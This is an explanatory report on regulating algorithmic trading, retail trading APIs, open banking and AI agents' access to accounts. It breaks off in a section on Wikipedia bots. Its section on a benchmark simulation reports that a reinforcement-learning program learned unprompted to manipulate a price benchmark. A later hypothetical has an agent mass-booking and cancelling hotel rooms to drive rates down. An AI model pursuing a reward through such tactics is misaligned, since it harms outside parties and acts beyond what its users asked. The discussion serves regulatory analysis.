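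Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014), a guide for the exchange's members, explains that one trader used to be directly responsible for each decision. Now that machines make many decisions, it is harder to prove intent or to find one person who can explain an order.

The label has to identify the whole chain of automatic steps that produced the order. If a firm's software has five components and an order passes through all of them in turn, the firm might label it 12345. If another order starts at component 5 and then passes through 3, 4 and 1, its label might be 5341. If the firm changes a component in a way that alters the algorithm's behaviour, it has to assign a new label. Investigators can then find all the orders that came from the same version of the same process.

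A customer's label can still be lost when an order passes between firms. If a broker passes on a customer's order unchanged, it must pass on the customer's label too. But if the broker's own algorithm changes the order, for instance by splitting it, the broker only has to send its own label. The exchange then needs the broker's records to trace the order to the customer's algorithm.

MiFID II extended tagging across the European Union from 2018. Trading venues must require their members to flag algorithmic orders, the algorithms used and the people who initiated the orders. The venues' records also identify the client and the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. An investigator can therefore distinguish a fund whose algorithm chose to sell from the broker whose algorithm chose when to send the order.

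Parsons, in *Algo flagging looms large in Germany*, reported that traders feared the German rule would harm trading volumes and the performance of trading systems. FinTech Futures' *Algo tagging* accepted that marking machine-generated orders was reasonable but questioned whether such a complex scheme went too far.

### Whether the ban and the tags changed conduct

The two prosecutions give little reason to think the ban deterred spoofing. Coscia started spoofing within weeks of the US ban taking effect in July 2011. Sarao learned of the ban in October 2010. In May 2013 his broker sent him a summary of the CFTC's guidance on it, and he replied that he would see the same people breaking the rules every day. But Coscia stopped once ICE contacted him, so a prompt inquiry may have mattered more to him than the law.

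But these men became famous because they broke the law, and their cases don't show whether the ban discouraged other traders. Official reports of suspected manipulation are not a reliable measure either. The FCA's *Market Watch* (2013) shows that UK firms sent 20 such reports in 2007 and 100 in 2012, but the regulator had been pressing them to report more. Researchers could isolate the effect of tagging by comparing suspicious order patterns on German exchanges before and after April 2014 with those on exchanges without a tagging rule.

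The CFTC made Coscia give up his $1.4 million profit, fined him another $1.4 million and barred him from trading for a year. But one of its commissioners argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton* (2013) that the trading ban should have been much longer to deter others.

Strict enforcement can also discourage useful trading. In The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms conviction for spoofing spree*, the commentator Pirrong warned that traders might pull back if they feared criminal charges for normal cancellations. Market depth would then fall, as it did after Milan introduced its fee. But the FCA argued that tolerating spoofers can damage trust in honest fast traders, because outsiders have trouble telling the two apart.

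### A program that learned to manipulate a benchmark

Coscia and Sarao told programmers what kind of deception they wanted. Michael Barr, Gabriel Rauterberg, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman studied whether a trading program could learn to manipulate a market without such instructions. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes their simulation.

The team built a market with an order book in which simulated traders had private reasons to buy and sell. Some versions also included a market maker. One program traded there while holding a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the market's average price weighted by volume. If trade *i* involves *qᵢ* shares at price *pᵢ*, this benchmark is

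*V* = Σ*pᵢqᵢ* / Σ*qᵢ*.

The program used reinforcement learning, so it tried different actions and came to favour those that earned higher rewards. Its reward was profit, and the team did not instruct it to move the benchmark.

Suppose other traders exchange 900 shares at $10, and the program has a contract to sell 10,000 shares at the benchmark price. If it buys 100 shares in the market at $10.20, the benchmark rises to

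(900 × $10 + 100 × $10.20) / 1,000 = $10.02.

The program overpays by $20 in the market, but its contract brings in an extra 10,000 × $0.02 = $200, so it gains $180 overall.

The program in the simulation found this kind of strategy by itself. It traded heavily at a loss, moved the benchmark and more than recovered the loss through its contract. The team ran the experiment with two learning methods, a deep Q-network that chose from a fixed list of actions and a deep deterministic policy gradient method that chose from a continuous range. Both produced trading that would probably count as unlawful manipulation if a person did it deliberately.

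The other traders in the market gained as a group, because the program was overpaying them. The main losers were outsiders with a financial stake in the benchmark. In the example, the people who sold the 100 shares gain $20, while the other party to the contract loses $200. Traders in the market therefore have little reason to report the program, unless they also hold contracts tied to the benchmark. An exchange that sees only the trades might mistake the program for an unskilled buyer.

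The result shows that this kind of manipulation can arise from an ordinary instruction to make money, but not how often it would happen in real markets. The researchers gave the program a contract that made manipulation profitable, and real exchanges have surveillance staff and more varied competitors. The manipulation it learned also used real trades, so the experiment is not evidence that it would learn to spoof. Azzutti (2024) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* that trading programs of this type might also learn to collude tacitly, avoiding competition with one another without any agreement between their owners.

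### Why laws that require intent fit such programs badly

To prove spoofing, a US regulator must show that the trader intended to cancel the orders. It does not have to show that the trader meant to manipulate the price, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2013). Reckless trading is not enough under the CFTC's guidance, quoted by Themis Trading. The benchmark strategy would fall outside the spoofing ban because the program's orders are meant to trade. A regulator would have to rely on general manipulation law, which Rauterberg says also requires proof of deliberate misconduct.

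The jury could infer Coscia's intent from what he asked Park to build. The developer of a learned program may have asked only for profit. The trained program might then produce the same suspicious trading records, even though no one wrote an incriminating email or a cancellation rule.

Order tags would also help less if the trader were a neural network. Sarao used different programs for false and genuine orders, but a single network could send both under one label. If the network kept learning while it traded, its behaviour could change without anyone editing a component, so a firm might not know when Eurex's rule required a new label.

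A trader can still intend manipulation when a program learned the strategy by itself. A trader who notices that the program makes money by manipulating a benchmark, and leaves it running for that reason, is making a deliberate choice. A developer who never checked what the program was doing is harder to hold liable. Under a strict intent requirement, that developer may even face less legal risk than one who monitors the program carefully and records what it does.

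### Proposed remedies and objections to them

In December 2023 Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which would have changed that incentive. The bill would have made anyone who deployed an AI system liable for its violations of securities law, regardless of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as close to a negligence standard. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

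UK law already worked somewhat like this when the FCA fined Coscia. The law defined market abuse partly by whether orders gave a false or misleading impression, and it ruled out a penalty if the trader had taken all reasonable precautions. The FCA found that Coscia acted deliberately, so his case did not test how well the rule would work when a trader gave a misleading impression by accident.

The main difficulty with a negligence rule is deciding which precautions are reasonable. A developer could test a program in a simulated market and check whether it trades at a loss when it holds a benchmark contract. After the experiment by Barr and his colleagues, a developer could hardly call that risk unforeseeable. But no test covers every strategy a program might learn, and extensive testing would be more expensive for small firms than for large ones. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by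 publishing a minimum set of tests.

A stronger objection to removing intent from criminal law is that prosecutors would have more freedom to charge honest traders whose cancellations merely looked suspicious. Coscia argued that the spoofing ban was too vague to be constitutional. Ripple rejected this partly because prosecutors can charge only people they believe intended to cancel their orders when placing them. A negligence standard therefore seems better suited to fines and trading bans than to prison sentences.

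Azzutti proposes defining manipulation more by the harm it does and combining criminal with administrative penalties. Defining it by harm would avoid the need to prove that a program had criminal intent, but harm can be hard to measure. The FCA found that Coscia had no significant effect on the price of ICE's products, even though he profited at other traders' expense. A rule that covered only lasting price changes might not have applied to him. A useful definition of harm would have to include false signals about supply and demand.

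Azzutti also recommends surveillance across markets. This would especially help with the benchmark problem, because a regulator could see both the losses on the exchange and the gains on the contract. But firms would have to share a lot of sensitive data, and no single exchange could carry out the surveillance alone.

Delegated agents could raise the same problem on ordinary websites. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest hotel room in town. The agent learns to reserve ten rooms, cancel them all the evening before and rebook one after the hotel's pricing software cuts its rates to fill the rest. The hotel could use a credential to identify which company's agent made the bookings, but not to determine whether the user asked for this tactic or the agent learned it. A record of the user's instructions could settle that, much as Park's testimony did for Coscia. Since such records could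 contain private information, the agent's developer might keep them and disclose them only in a dispute. Meanwhile, the hotel could limit each user's cancellable bookings without having to prove anyone's intent.

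## India's rules for ordinary investors' trading programs

Most of the trading programs in the earlier cases belonged to firms or professional traders. India also lets ordinary people automate trades in their own accounts, under rules that took full effect on 1 April 2026. The rules are stricter if a customer's program sends orders quickly or comes from a commercial provider.

India's rules for ordinary investors' trading programs began with *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the national market regulator. Large investors could already trade by algorithm through direct market access. Ordinary investors increasingly wanted to do the same, and brokers were already offering them APIs. SEBI wanted to allow this with checks to protect investors and the market. According to Finsec Law Advisors'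 *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, the circular formally recognised automated orders sent through a broker's API as algorithmic trading.

### The broker answers for the program

As in the United States, the broker carries most of the responsibility. If a customer uses a commercial provider's program, the broker is legally the principal and the provider is its agent, so the broker answers for the provider's conduct. SEBI doesn't regulate providers, but an exchange must approve each one and the broker must vet it. The broker alone handles customers' complaints. Zerodha, a large Indian broker, expects these rules to stop brokers from working with unscrupulous providers.

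SEBI lets brokers and providers share subscription fees and trading commissions, as long as customers can see all the charges and the arrangement creates no conflict of interest. But a broker that earns a commission on each trade gains when a provider's program trades often, even if the customer doesn't benefit.

The broker gives each customer an API key and accepts orders only from a fixed network address on its list. The address shows where an order came from and stops a thief from using a stolen key on another connection. Every automated order also carries an identifier from the exchange. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) rejects orders with an invalid identifier and can use a kill switch to stop all orders from one registered program.

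According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, programs also may not send market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. The broker Dhan converts them into limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price. An order to sell a ₹100 share might then trade at no less than ₹98. During the Flash Crash, a limit like that would have prevented a sale at one cent. But a limit order may not trade at all, so the program has to check what happened to it.

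### Three users

Suppose a hobbyist writes a program that buys shares in an index fund whenever the price falls by 2%. It sends a few orders a week, far below the threshold of 10 a second on each exchange, so nobody has to register it or review its strategy. The hobbyist runs the program at home from a fixed IP address registered with the broker. The hobbyist can change the address no more than once a week and has to log in again every day. The broker attaches a generic identifier to the orders and checks that the account has enough money to cover them, but the hobbyist bears any losses from the strategy.

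Another user's program sells 12 options and buys 12 others as protection, all within one second. The broker, Dhan, used to accept 25 orders a second, so all 24 would have gone through. Since March 2026 it has accepted only 10. If the program sends the sales first, Dhan accepts 10 of them and rejects the other 14 orders, leaving the user with no protection. The user could avoid this by buying the protection first and spreading the orders over three seconds.

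A customer whose program needs to exceed the speed threshold has to register it with the exchange through the broker, and get new approval whenever its logic changes. The customer's spouse, dependent children and dependent parents may also use the registered program, but friends may not. Customers can't avoid the threshold by opening several API keys, because only one key per customer can run an unregistered program, according to Zerodha's reply in the comments on its article *A comprehensive overview of NSE's circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025).

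A third user subscribes to what SEBI calls a "black box", a commercial program whose provider keeps its method secret. The provider must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on the program. It must also register the program, no matter how slowly it trades, and register it again as new if the method changes. The program runs on the broker's server, so the customer doesn't need a fixed IP address. Customers of several brokers may use the same program under one identifier, so the exchange can stop it for all of them.

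These conditions are hard on small sellers. NSE does not let a provider host black-box programs for several outside analysts, so an analyst who wants to sell such a program must also become an approved provider.

### Eight months of delays

SEBI planned to start applying the rules on 1 August 2025, but NSE published its detailed operating rules only on 22 July. Brokers and providers asked for more time, and SEBI moved the start to 1 October. The exchanges then changed some of the rules in the second half of September, and most brokers said they could not adapt their systems in time, so SEBI postponed full application again (SEBI, 2025).

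One source of confusion was where programs had to run. In May 2025, Zerodha's summary of the standards said that every program had to run on a broker's cloud servers, even those customers wrote themselves. Zerodha told a worried customer that this would change. NSE eventually required broker hosting only for programs from brokers and providers, and told people who write their own to run them from their own fixed IP address.

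Brokers that were ready could start on 1 October. SEBI gave the others three deadlines: apply to register an API product and at least one strategy by 31 October, finish registration by 30 November, and join a test session by 3 January 2026. From 5 January, SEBI barred brokers that missed these deadlines from taking on new retail customers for API trading. This put pressure on slow brokers without cutting off people who already had programs running.

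### What the rules cost users

The broker Zerodha said the rules greatly reduced the regulatory risk of offering an API, so it cut the price of its market data from ₹2,000 (about $24) to ₹500 a month. It had already made order placement free in March 2025. A clear rule can therefore encourage an operator to open its interface, even if the rule adds work.

The fixed address caused more trouble. One customer commenting on Zerodha's post was willing to pay for one but said that two large internet providers wouldn't sell it to households. Another thought renting a cloud server was "overkill" for a small investor. A third, who placed about 12 orders a day through two brokers and already had two fixed addresses, wasn't sure his or her set-up would still work. These are only a few comments, but they show that the burden falls on people whose orders put almost no load on an exchange.

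Programs also can't run unattended for long. *SEBI's new algo trading rules kick in on April 1*, from the broker FYERS, warned customers that they would have to complete a two-factor login every day because the method that had kept their systems running continuously was ending.

Some users also worried about keeping their strategies secret. One asked why anyone should have to show NSE a strategy that took a lot of work to develop. Zerodha replied that institutions already do so and that NSE must keep the details confidential. SEBI has told the exchanges to work out further protections, such as encrypted submissions.

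### Customers in the wrong category

No public figures seem to exist on how many people trade under the new rules, how many have complained or how much they have lost. On 20 November 2026, NSE warned brokers and providers not to classify ordinary customers as "tech-savvy", SEBI's term for people who write their own programs. This warning is the best evidence of how the rules work in practice. Akila News' *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026) reports that investors who use a vendor's ready-made program cannot have fixed-address access.

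A slow program needs no registration if the customer wrote it, while a provider's program needs registration at any speed and must run on the broker's server. A provider can avoid both requirements if its customers claim they wrote the program, which is probably why mislabelling happens.

Those customers may also lose protection. According to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026), brokers must have each tech-savvy customer sign a statement confirming eligibility and waiving the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the program's logic. This waiver is reasonable for someone who wrote the program, but not for someone who bought it and can't inspect it.

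A broker that fails to get the statement may have to pay ₹5,000 per customer, up to ₹100,000 (roughly $1,100). The penalty reaches that maximum at 20 customers, so a broker missing 1,000 statements pays no more than one missing 20. Because the penalty is for missing paperwork, a broker could also avoid it by persuading ineligible customers to sign. NSE may have stronger sanctions for deliberate mislabelling, but this penalty is too small to deter a large broker.

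### Whether AI agents may trade

Several Indian brokers now connect customers' accounts to AI assistants, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside software. Most of these connections let the assistant view account information but not place trades. Bajaj Broking (2026) launched a ChatGPT plugin that answers questions about a customer's holdings, orders and funds. Kotak Neo does not allow orders through its connection, to prevent unauthorised transactions and accidental trades.

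Zerodha also describes its connection as read-only, and customers can revoke it at any time. But Zerodha makes an exception for "good till triggered" orders, which wait until the price reaches a chosen level, so an assistant could set up a trade that happens later. Rupeezy lets assistants buy and sell shares and derivatives on a customer's command.

Customers can also bypass a read-only connection by giving an agent their own API key. Enterprise DNA's *aranjan/kite-mcp* (2026) lists an outside developer's connector that places orders through Zerodha. In a July 2026 post, Zerodha suggested that AI models might become the main way many customers use their accounts, and noted that people can now build their own agents.

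SEBI's circular does not mention AI agents, and they fit poorly into its categories. NSE defines automated trading as software that generates orders when "certain specified parameters" are met. The hobbyist's 2% rule fits that definition well, but an agent told to "buy something promising" has no such parameters and may choose differently if asked again tomorrow. NSE still treats every order that reaches a broker through a customer's API as algorithmic, so the agent's orders would need an identifier.

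A company that sold such an agent would probably be selling a black box, because customers could neither see nor reproduce the agent's reasoning. It would then need a detailed research report on the agent's strategy, even though the agent might devise a new one each morning. If updates to the underlying AI model counted as changes in logic, the company would have to register the agent again after each update. Strategies must also run on the broker's server, but most large AI models run in their developers' data centres.

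An agent that a customer builds at home faces almost none of these rules. At 10 orders a second, a program could send 225,000 orders in NSE's trading day of six and a quarter hours without registration. Zerodha limits customers to 3,000 a day and says very few reach that. An AI agent that takes five seconds to decide on each order would send at most 4,500. The threshold may protect the exchange from too many messages, but it does little to protect an owner whose agent puts all their savings into one bad trade.

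Stricter rules for commercial programs make sense because a provider's mistake can harm thousands of customers at once, while a hobbyist's mistake mostly hurts the hobbyist. That reasoning is weaker if thousands of hobbyists build agents on the same AI model. Their agents might react to the same news in the same way, and because unregistered programs carry a generic identifier, the exchange could not easily see what those agents had in common or stop only them.

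It is also unclear who counts as the author of a program that an AI writes. Zerodha said in 2025 that a programmer who only writes code for a customer's strategy does not need to register, and an AI coding tool might be exempt for the same reason. But NSE now reserves fixed-address access for people who use programming knowledge to develop their own algorithms. A customer who can't read the code could hardly sign an honest statement that they meet this condition.

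SEBI is preparing separate guidelines on AI. Its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said in October 2026 that they would include kill switches, human oversight and accountability standards, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). SEBI is also considering a controlled environment for testing AI tools. In mid-November Pandey said the guidelines would come soon and would keep critical decisions under human supervision (IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026)). A week later, Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who pays when automated advice goes wrong. The guidelines may not cover agents that customers build themselves, because Pandey described accountability for regulated firms.

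### The British case for relying on existing duties

In Britain, the regulatory lawyer Aydin Bonabi argues in *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance* (2026) that trading with AI doesn't need its own rules. Customers have used automated programs for decades. They choose the strategy and the broker provides access to the market, so an AI that turns plain English into orders changes only how customers give instructions. Britain's Consumer Duty already requires financial firms to work towards good outcomes for ordinary customers, and its Senior Managers regime makes named executives answerable for their part of the business.

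Bonabi would still ask a firm hard questions before it launched such a product. Can it limit what the AI may do in an account? Can it reconstruct the customer's request, the AI's interpretation and the final order six months later? What happens if a model update makes the same request produce a different trade? Bonabi founded a company that sells compliance software, so has a commercial interest in firms taking these questions seriously, but they are good ones. A firm couldn't answer the second with an Indian order identifier alone.

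The argument works best when a customer tells an AI exactly what to buy, and is weaker when the AI picks the investment, because the strategy no longer comes from the customer. Bonabi accepts that the legal analysis gets harder as a product moves from carrying out orders towards giving advice. Existing duties also help less when a customer connects an outside agent, because the broker receives only the orders and has no record of what the customer asked for.

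General duties have an advantage when AI models change often. A British firm could test each update and decide whether it was safe, while an Indian provider might have to register its program again every time. But India's ban on market orders and its cap on unregistered programs work even if no one understands how a program makes its decisions. SEBI could keep those limits for AI agents and replace the research report with tests of how an agent behaves.

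## Open banking: dedicated interfaces in place of shared passwords

Indian brokers opened APIs to customers' programs partly because automated trading brings them business. Banks had less to gain from outside budgeting and payment apps. In the European Union and Britain, they built interfaces for these apps because regulators required them to, an arrangement called open banking. By then, the apps had been logging in to accounts with customers' passwords for years.

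### Logging in as the customer

From the late 1990s, companies offered to show a person's accounts at several banks on one page. The customer handed over the username and password for each bank. The company's program then logged in regularly as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the web pages, a method known as screen scraping. Some payment firms also logged in as the customer. When a German shopper paid through Sofort, its software logged in to the shopper's bank and transferred the money to the shop.

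Banks had good reasons to object to password sharing. A budgeting app only needed to read transactions, but the password gave it access to everything the customer could see, and sometimes the power to move money. A break-in at the app company could expose passwords for many banks. Like Amazon with Comet, a bank often couldn't suspend the app without shutting out the customer. Customers had a similar problem, since changing a password cut off every app that used it.

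Banks also had a commercial motive, because an app with access to all of a customer's finances can suggest a rival's cheaper loan. German banks' terms forbade customers to enter their login codes on other companies' sites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority ruled that these terms unlawfully hindered services like Sofort. Customers used the apps despite the risks because their own bank seldom showed accounts held elsewhere, and because the apps let a lender check their income in minutes instead of waiting for paper statements.

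### Access without a contract

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect in January 2018. It gave customers the right to use outside services that read their account information or start payments for them. A bank can't require a contract with the outside firm first, so in practice it can't charge for access. The technical rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which applied in full from September 2019.

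An outside firm must have authorisation from a national regulator and carry liability insurance. It identifies itself to banks with a certificate, an electronic document that a bank's server can check automatically. The certificate lists the firm's authorisation number, its regulator and the services it may provide, so a bank can see, for example, that a budgeting firm may read accounts but not start payments.

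If a customer reports a payment they didn't authorise, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. It can then recover the money from the payment firm if that firm was at fault. A bank may block an authorised firm only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the incident to its regulator. Amazon, by contrast, did not need such evidence to block Meta's shopping agent.

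### One request, from consent to revocation

A customer in France who wants a budgeting app to follow one current account would typically go through these steps:

1. The customer chooses the bank in the app and agrees to share that account's balance and transactions.
2. The app's server contacts the bank's interface and presents its certificate. The bank must start the login on the strength of the customer's consent.
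3. The bank's own app opens, and the customer logs in there, perhaps with a fingerprint. The budgeting app never receives the password.
4. The bank issues a token, a long random code that works only for this app and this account.
5. The app sends the token with each request and gets the same information that the customer would see, except for sensitive payment data.
6. After 180 days at most, the customer has to log in at the bank again.
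7. When the customer withdraws consent, the token stops working. The password and the customer's other apps are unaffected.

The regulation also sets a rate limit. The app may request data whenever the customer is actively asking for it, but otherwise no more than four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the app's owner agree on more and the customer consents. Each token belongs to one customer, so the bank can count requests per customer, and an app with 100,000 customers can make 400,000 background requests a day.

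An EU customer usually has to approve the amount and recipient of each payment at the bank. Britain has added variable recurring payments, which let an outside firm make payments within limits the customer sets once, such as £200 per payment and £500 a month. The largest banks are required to support these only for transfers between a customer's own accounts. An AI agent with a spending budget would need much the same arrangement, but with permission to pay other people.

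### Equal performance and a fallback

A bank may either build a dedicated interface or let identified firms use the login pages its customers use. If it builds one, it must give outside firms free documentation, somewhere to test their software and three months' notice of changes. *Obligations for a dedicated interface*, Article 32 of the regulation, requires the interface to always be as available and as fast as the bank's own online service. The bank must publish figures for both every quarter. A bill in the US Senate would place similar duties on online platforms.

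Article 33, *Contingency measures for a dedicated interface*, covers failures. If five requests in a row get no answer within 30 seconds, outside firms may presume that the interface is down and use the customer's own login pages until it recovers. They have to identify themselves, log the data they read, and justify using the login pages if their regulator asks.

App companies wanted this fallback because they feared that banks would close the old access method and neglect the new interface. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, opposed it in 2017, arguing that banks would have to pay for two interfaces and that security would suffer. The final rule exempts a bank from providing the fallback if outside firms have used its new interface widely for three months and the bank fixes problems promptly.

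The exemption gives banks a reason to build a good interface, since a bad one obliges them to let programs back into their customers' pages. But regulators revoke it only after the bank has fallen short for more than two weeks, and the bank then has up to two months to set up this fallback. An app could have only a poor interface to use for over ten weeks, long enough for a small company to lose most of its customers at that bank.

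### How reliable the British interfaces are

Britain went further than PSD2 required. In 2017 its competition authority ordered the nine largest current-account banks to build interfaces to a common standard and pay for the organisation that maintains that standard, now called Open Banking Limited. The UK version of the EU rules has since made a dedicated interface compulsory for certain providers and accounts, according to the FCA's *Access interface options*.

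The interfaces are busy, and use is still growing. These are the monthly totals from Open Banking Limited:

| | July 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User connections | 15.16 million | 18.81 million | +24% |
| Payments | 29.89 million | 40.16 million | +34% |
| Requests to banks | 2.04 billion | 2.81 billion | +38% |

A person who uses two apps may count as two connections, so there are fewer people than connections. Variable recurring payments made up 7.73 million of the June payments.

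Open Banking Limited's *API Performance Stats* reports that 2.92 billion requests succeeded in September 2026 and 14.2 million, or 0.48%, failed. Most failures were in a category that includes errors in the app's own request, such as data in the wrong format. Technical failures made up 0.08% of all requests. The average response took about a third of a second. Weighted by use, the interfaces were available 99.79% of the time, equivalent to about an hour and a half of downtime in the month.

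Some banks were less reliable than the average. Before weighting, most functions at Coutts, a private bank, were available 96.67% of the time, or a full day of downtime in September. Bank of Ireland's British arm was at 97.33%, or about 19 hours of downtime. Both banks' figures were higher when weighted towards the most heavily used functions, so many customers may not have noticed.

Individual banks' reports suggest that open-banking interfaces can perform as well as internet banking. Cater Allen's *Our performance* reports that the small bank's open-banking interface took 477 milliseconds to return payment information in September, compared with 1,476 for its internet banking. The difference may be overstated if the internet banking time includes preparing a page for a person to read. Santander's *Our performance and availability* puts its error rate between 0.02% and 0.26% from April to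 June 2026, against a benchmark of 0.50%.

The banks supply all these figures themselves, and the figures leave out abandoned authorisations. If someone gives up at a confusing login page, that does not count as a failed request, so a bank could score well on every measure above and still drive away many of the people who try to connect an app.

### Obstacles at the login page

EU law bans banks from putting obstacles in the way of outside services, and gives examples such as extra registration and extra checks of the customer's consent. Banks and app companies disagreed about what else counted. In June 2020 the EBA published an opinion on the practices it considered to be obstacles. They included:

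- making customers log in twice for a payment when once would do,
- making them type in a long account number that the bank could have shown in a list,
- asking them to confirm to the bank a consent they had already given the app, and
- sending them to a web page to log in when the bank's own customers could use a fingerprint in its app.

Small obstacles add up. If each of three needless steps makes 10% of the remaining customers give up, 27% never finish. A bank can defend almost any one of these steps as a security measure, which makes them hard to police.

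Enforcement was slow too. In February 2021, 17 months after the technical rules took effect, the EBA had to tell national regulators to make banks remove the remaining obstacles. Someone has since submitted a question to the EBA, *Supervisory obligations of NCAs under Article 32(2)*, about what monitoring and stress-testing of interfaces regulators are supposed to carry out. Banks could obstruct access mainly because they controlled the login, which every connection has to pass through. PSD2 could set a uniform standard for uptime far more easily than for how tedious a login may be.

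### The next EU regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. *PSD3 and PSR published*, by the law firm Matheson, lists uneven open-banking performance among the problems the two laws address.

Under the agreed text, banks must provide a dedicated interface, with some exceptions. They must also give customers a dashboard where they can see, withdraw or restore each firm's access, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Binar's summary says the regulation lists forbidden obstacles, such as requiring customers to type in account identifiers or log in more often than necessary. It also bans scraping by firms that don't identify themselves. The lawyers Zammit and Savona explain that the EBA will write standards for performance, uptime and fallback.

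Better Regulation's *Provision of dedicated access interfaces* (2024) reproduces a draft under which a bank with a dedicated interface would not have to permanently maintain a second one as a fallback. This would save banks money and make accounts safer, but it would also remove the automatic penalty for a bad interface. App companies would then depend more on regulators, who were slow to act under PSD2.

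The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its first-reading position on both laws by 27 votes to none on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). The European Parliament must also approve that text before publication. The regulation takes effect in stages 18 to 21 months after publication, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so its rules are unlikely to apply before the middle of 2028.

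### The price of access in the United States

American banks began replacing password scraping even though no law required them to. In 2017, for example, JPMorgan Chase agreed to send data through an API to Intuit, which then owned the budgeting app Mint. Private deals like this can eliminate shared passwords, but they leave the bank free to set the terms.

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act entitles consumers to their financial data in electronic form. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement this. Banks above a certain size would have to provide an interface for authorised apps, answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month and charge nothing. Unlike PSD2, the rule did not give outside firms a right to start payments.

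Banking groups immediately sued the CFPB in Kentucky. They argued that the law gave consumers a right to their own data, but did not let the CFPB make banks hand it to other companies free of charge. The law's definition of "consumer" includes an agent or representative acting for a person, so part of the dispute is over whether a commercial app qualifies. Under new leadership in 2025, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, then decided to rewrite it. That October the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it had finished the rewrite.

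JPMorgan had meanwhile told data aggregators, the firms that connect apps to banks, that it would charge them. Press reports in July 2025 put the proposed bill for Plaid, one of the largest, at about $300 million a year, or roughly three-quarters of its revenue. The two companies agreed on paid access that September but did not publish the price.

JPMorgan's argument about cost has some merit, because interfaces are expensive to run and aggregators sell the data they get through them. The bank found that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Plaid replied that customers had authorised the other requests too, and that an app can't warn of an overdraft if it checks the account only when the customer opens the app.

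British traffic is similarly lopsided. In September 2026, 79% of successful requests were to read accounts and only 6% were for payments, though the figures don't show how often a customer was present. Heavy background traffic seems to be normal for these apps, which supports a limit like the EU's four visits a day more than a fee on every request. A fee tied to the cost of extra requests could also be fair, but outsiders can't check whether the price reflects the cost when contracts are private.

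Banks also object to sharing data on security grounds. Marchand (2026), in *Your bank data are being stolen*, argues that forcing banks to share data with aggregators raises the risk of identity theft. An aggregator that holds data from thousands of banks is an attractive target. Tokens limit what a thief could do with stolen access, but they don't protect data that the aggregator has already copied. Charging aggregators for access doesn't make them safer either. The EU addresses part of the security risk by requiring aggregators to be licensed and insured, while the United States has no equivalent federal licence.

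Data firms answer that the information belongs to customers, who already pay for their accounts through fees and low interest on deposits. They also point out that a bank can price out its competitors if it sets the price of the data they need. This seems the greater danger, because a bank that may charge whatever it likes can meet every standard for speed and uptime and still shut out small apps. Developers made the same complaint when social networks raised their prices for data.

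Data-access fees are now the main issue in the CFPB's rewrite of its open-banking rule. In August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing the bureau's new proposal (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). The bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS (2026, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Experts expected either banks or data firms to sue, depending on the fees the rule allowed (Berry, 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

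### Letting AI agents into bank accounts

On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside AI agent into its customers' accounts. Faridi (2026) reports in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* that he argued unrestricted access would expose customers and the bank to unacceptable risks. PYMNTS describes the refusal as covering agents that the bank has not vetted, which leaves room for approved ones. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller American banks already give agents access. Customers who want to use an agent could switch to one of these banks, but moving their salary, mortgage and bills would be a lot of trouble.

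An EU bank has less freedom to refuse. Under the technical rules, access depends on a firm's authorisation and the customer's consent, with no exception for firms that use AI. An AI company with the right authorisation could therefore claim the same access as a budgeting app. It would also carry insurance and answer to a regulator, much as a broker does on a stock exchange. But people who build an agent at home can't get a certificate, so they would have to connect through an authorised firm and accept its conditions.

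The four-visit limit would also need interpreting. Suppose a customer asks an agent on Monday to pay the rent as soon as their salary arrives, which happens on Thursday. If the Monday instruction counts as an active request, the agent may check the account any number of times until then. Otherwise, it gets four visits a day, which is plenty for paying rent but too few to catch an overdraft within minutes.

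## Wikipedia, Twitter and Reddit: who controls access for programs

An EU bank must give access to any authorised budgeting app. Most websites have no such duty, so whoever runs an interface can decide who uses it, what it costs and when it closes. On Wikipedia, volunteers decide which programs may edit, while the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. On Twitter (renamed X in July 2023) and Reddit, the company decides. Both companies gave developers free APIs for about 15 years, then in 2023 began charging prices that many apps and researchers could not afford.

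### Getting a bot approved on Wikipedia

Suppose an editor writes a program that replaces dead links in articles with archived copies. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, which covers the English-language edition, the editor would go through these steps:

1. The editor creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name. The bot's user page names the editor's own account as its operator.
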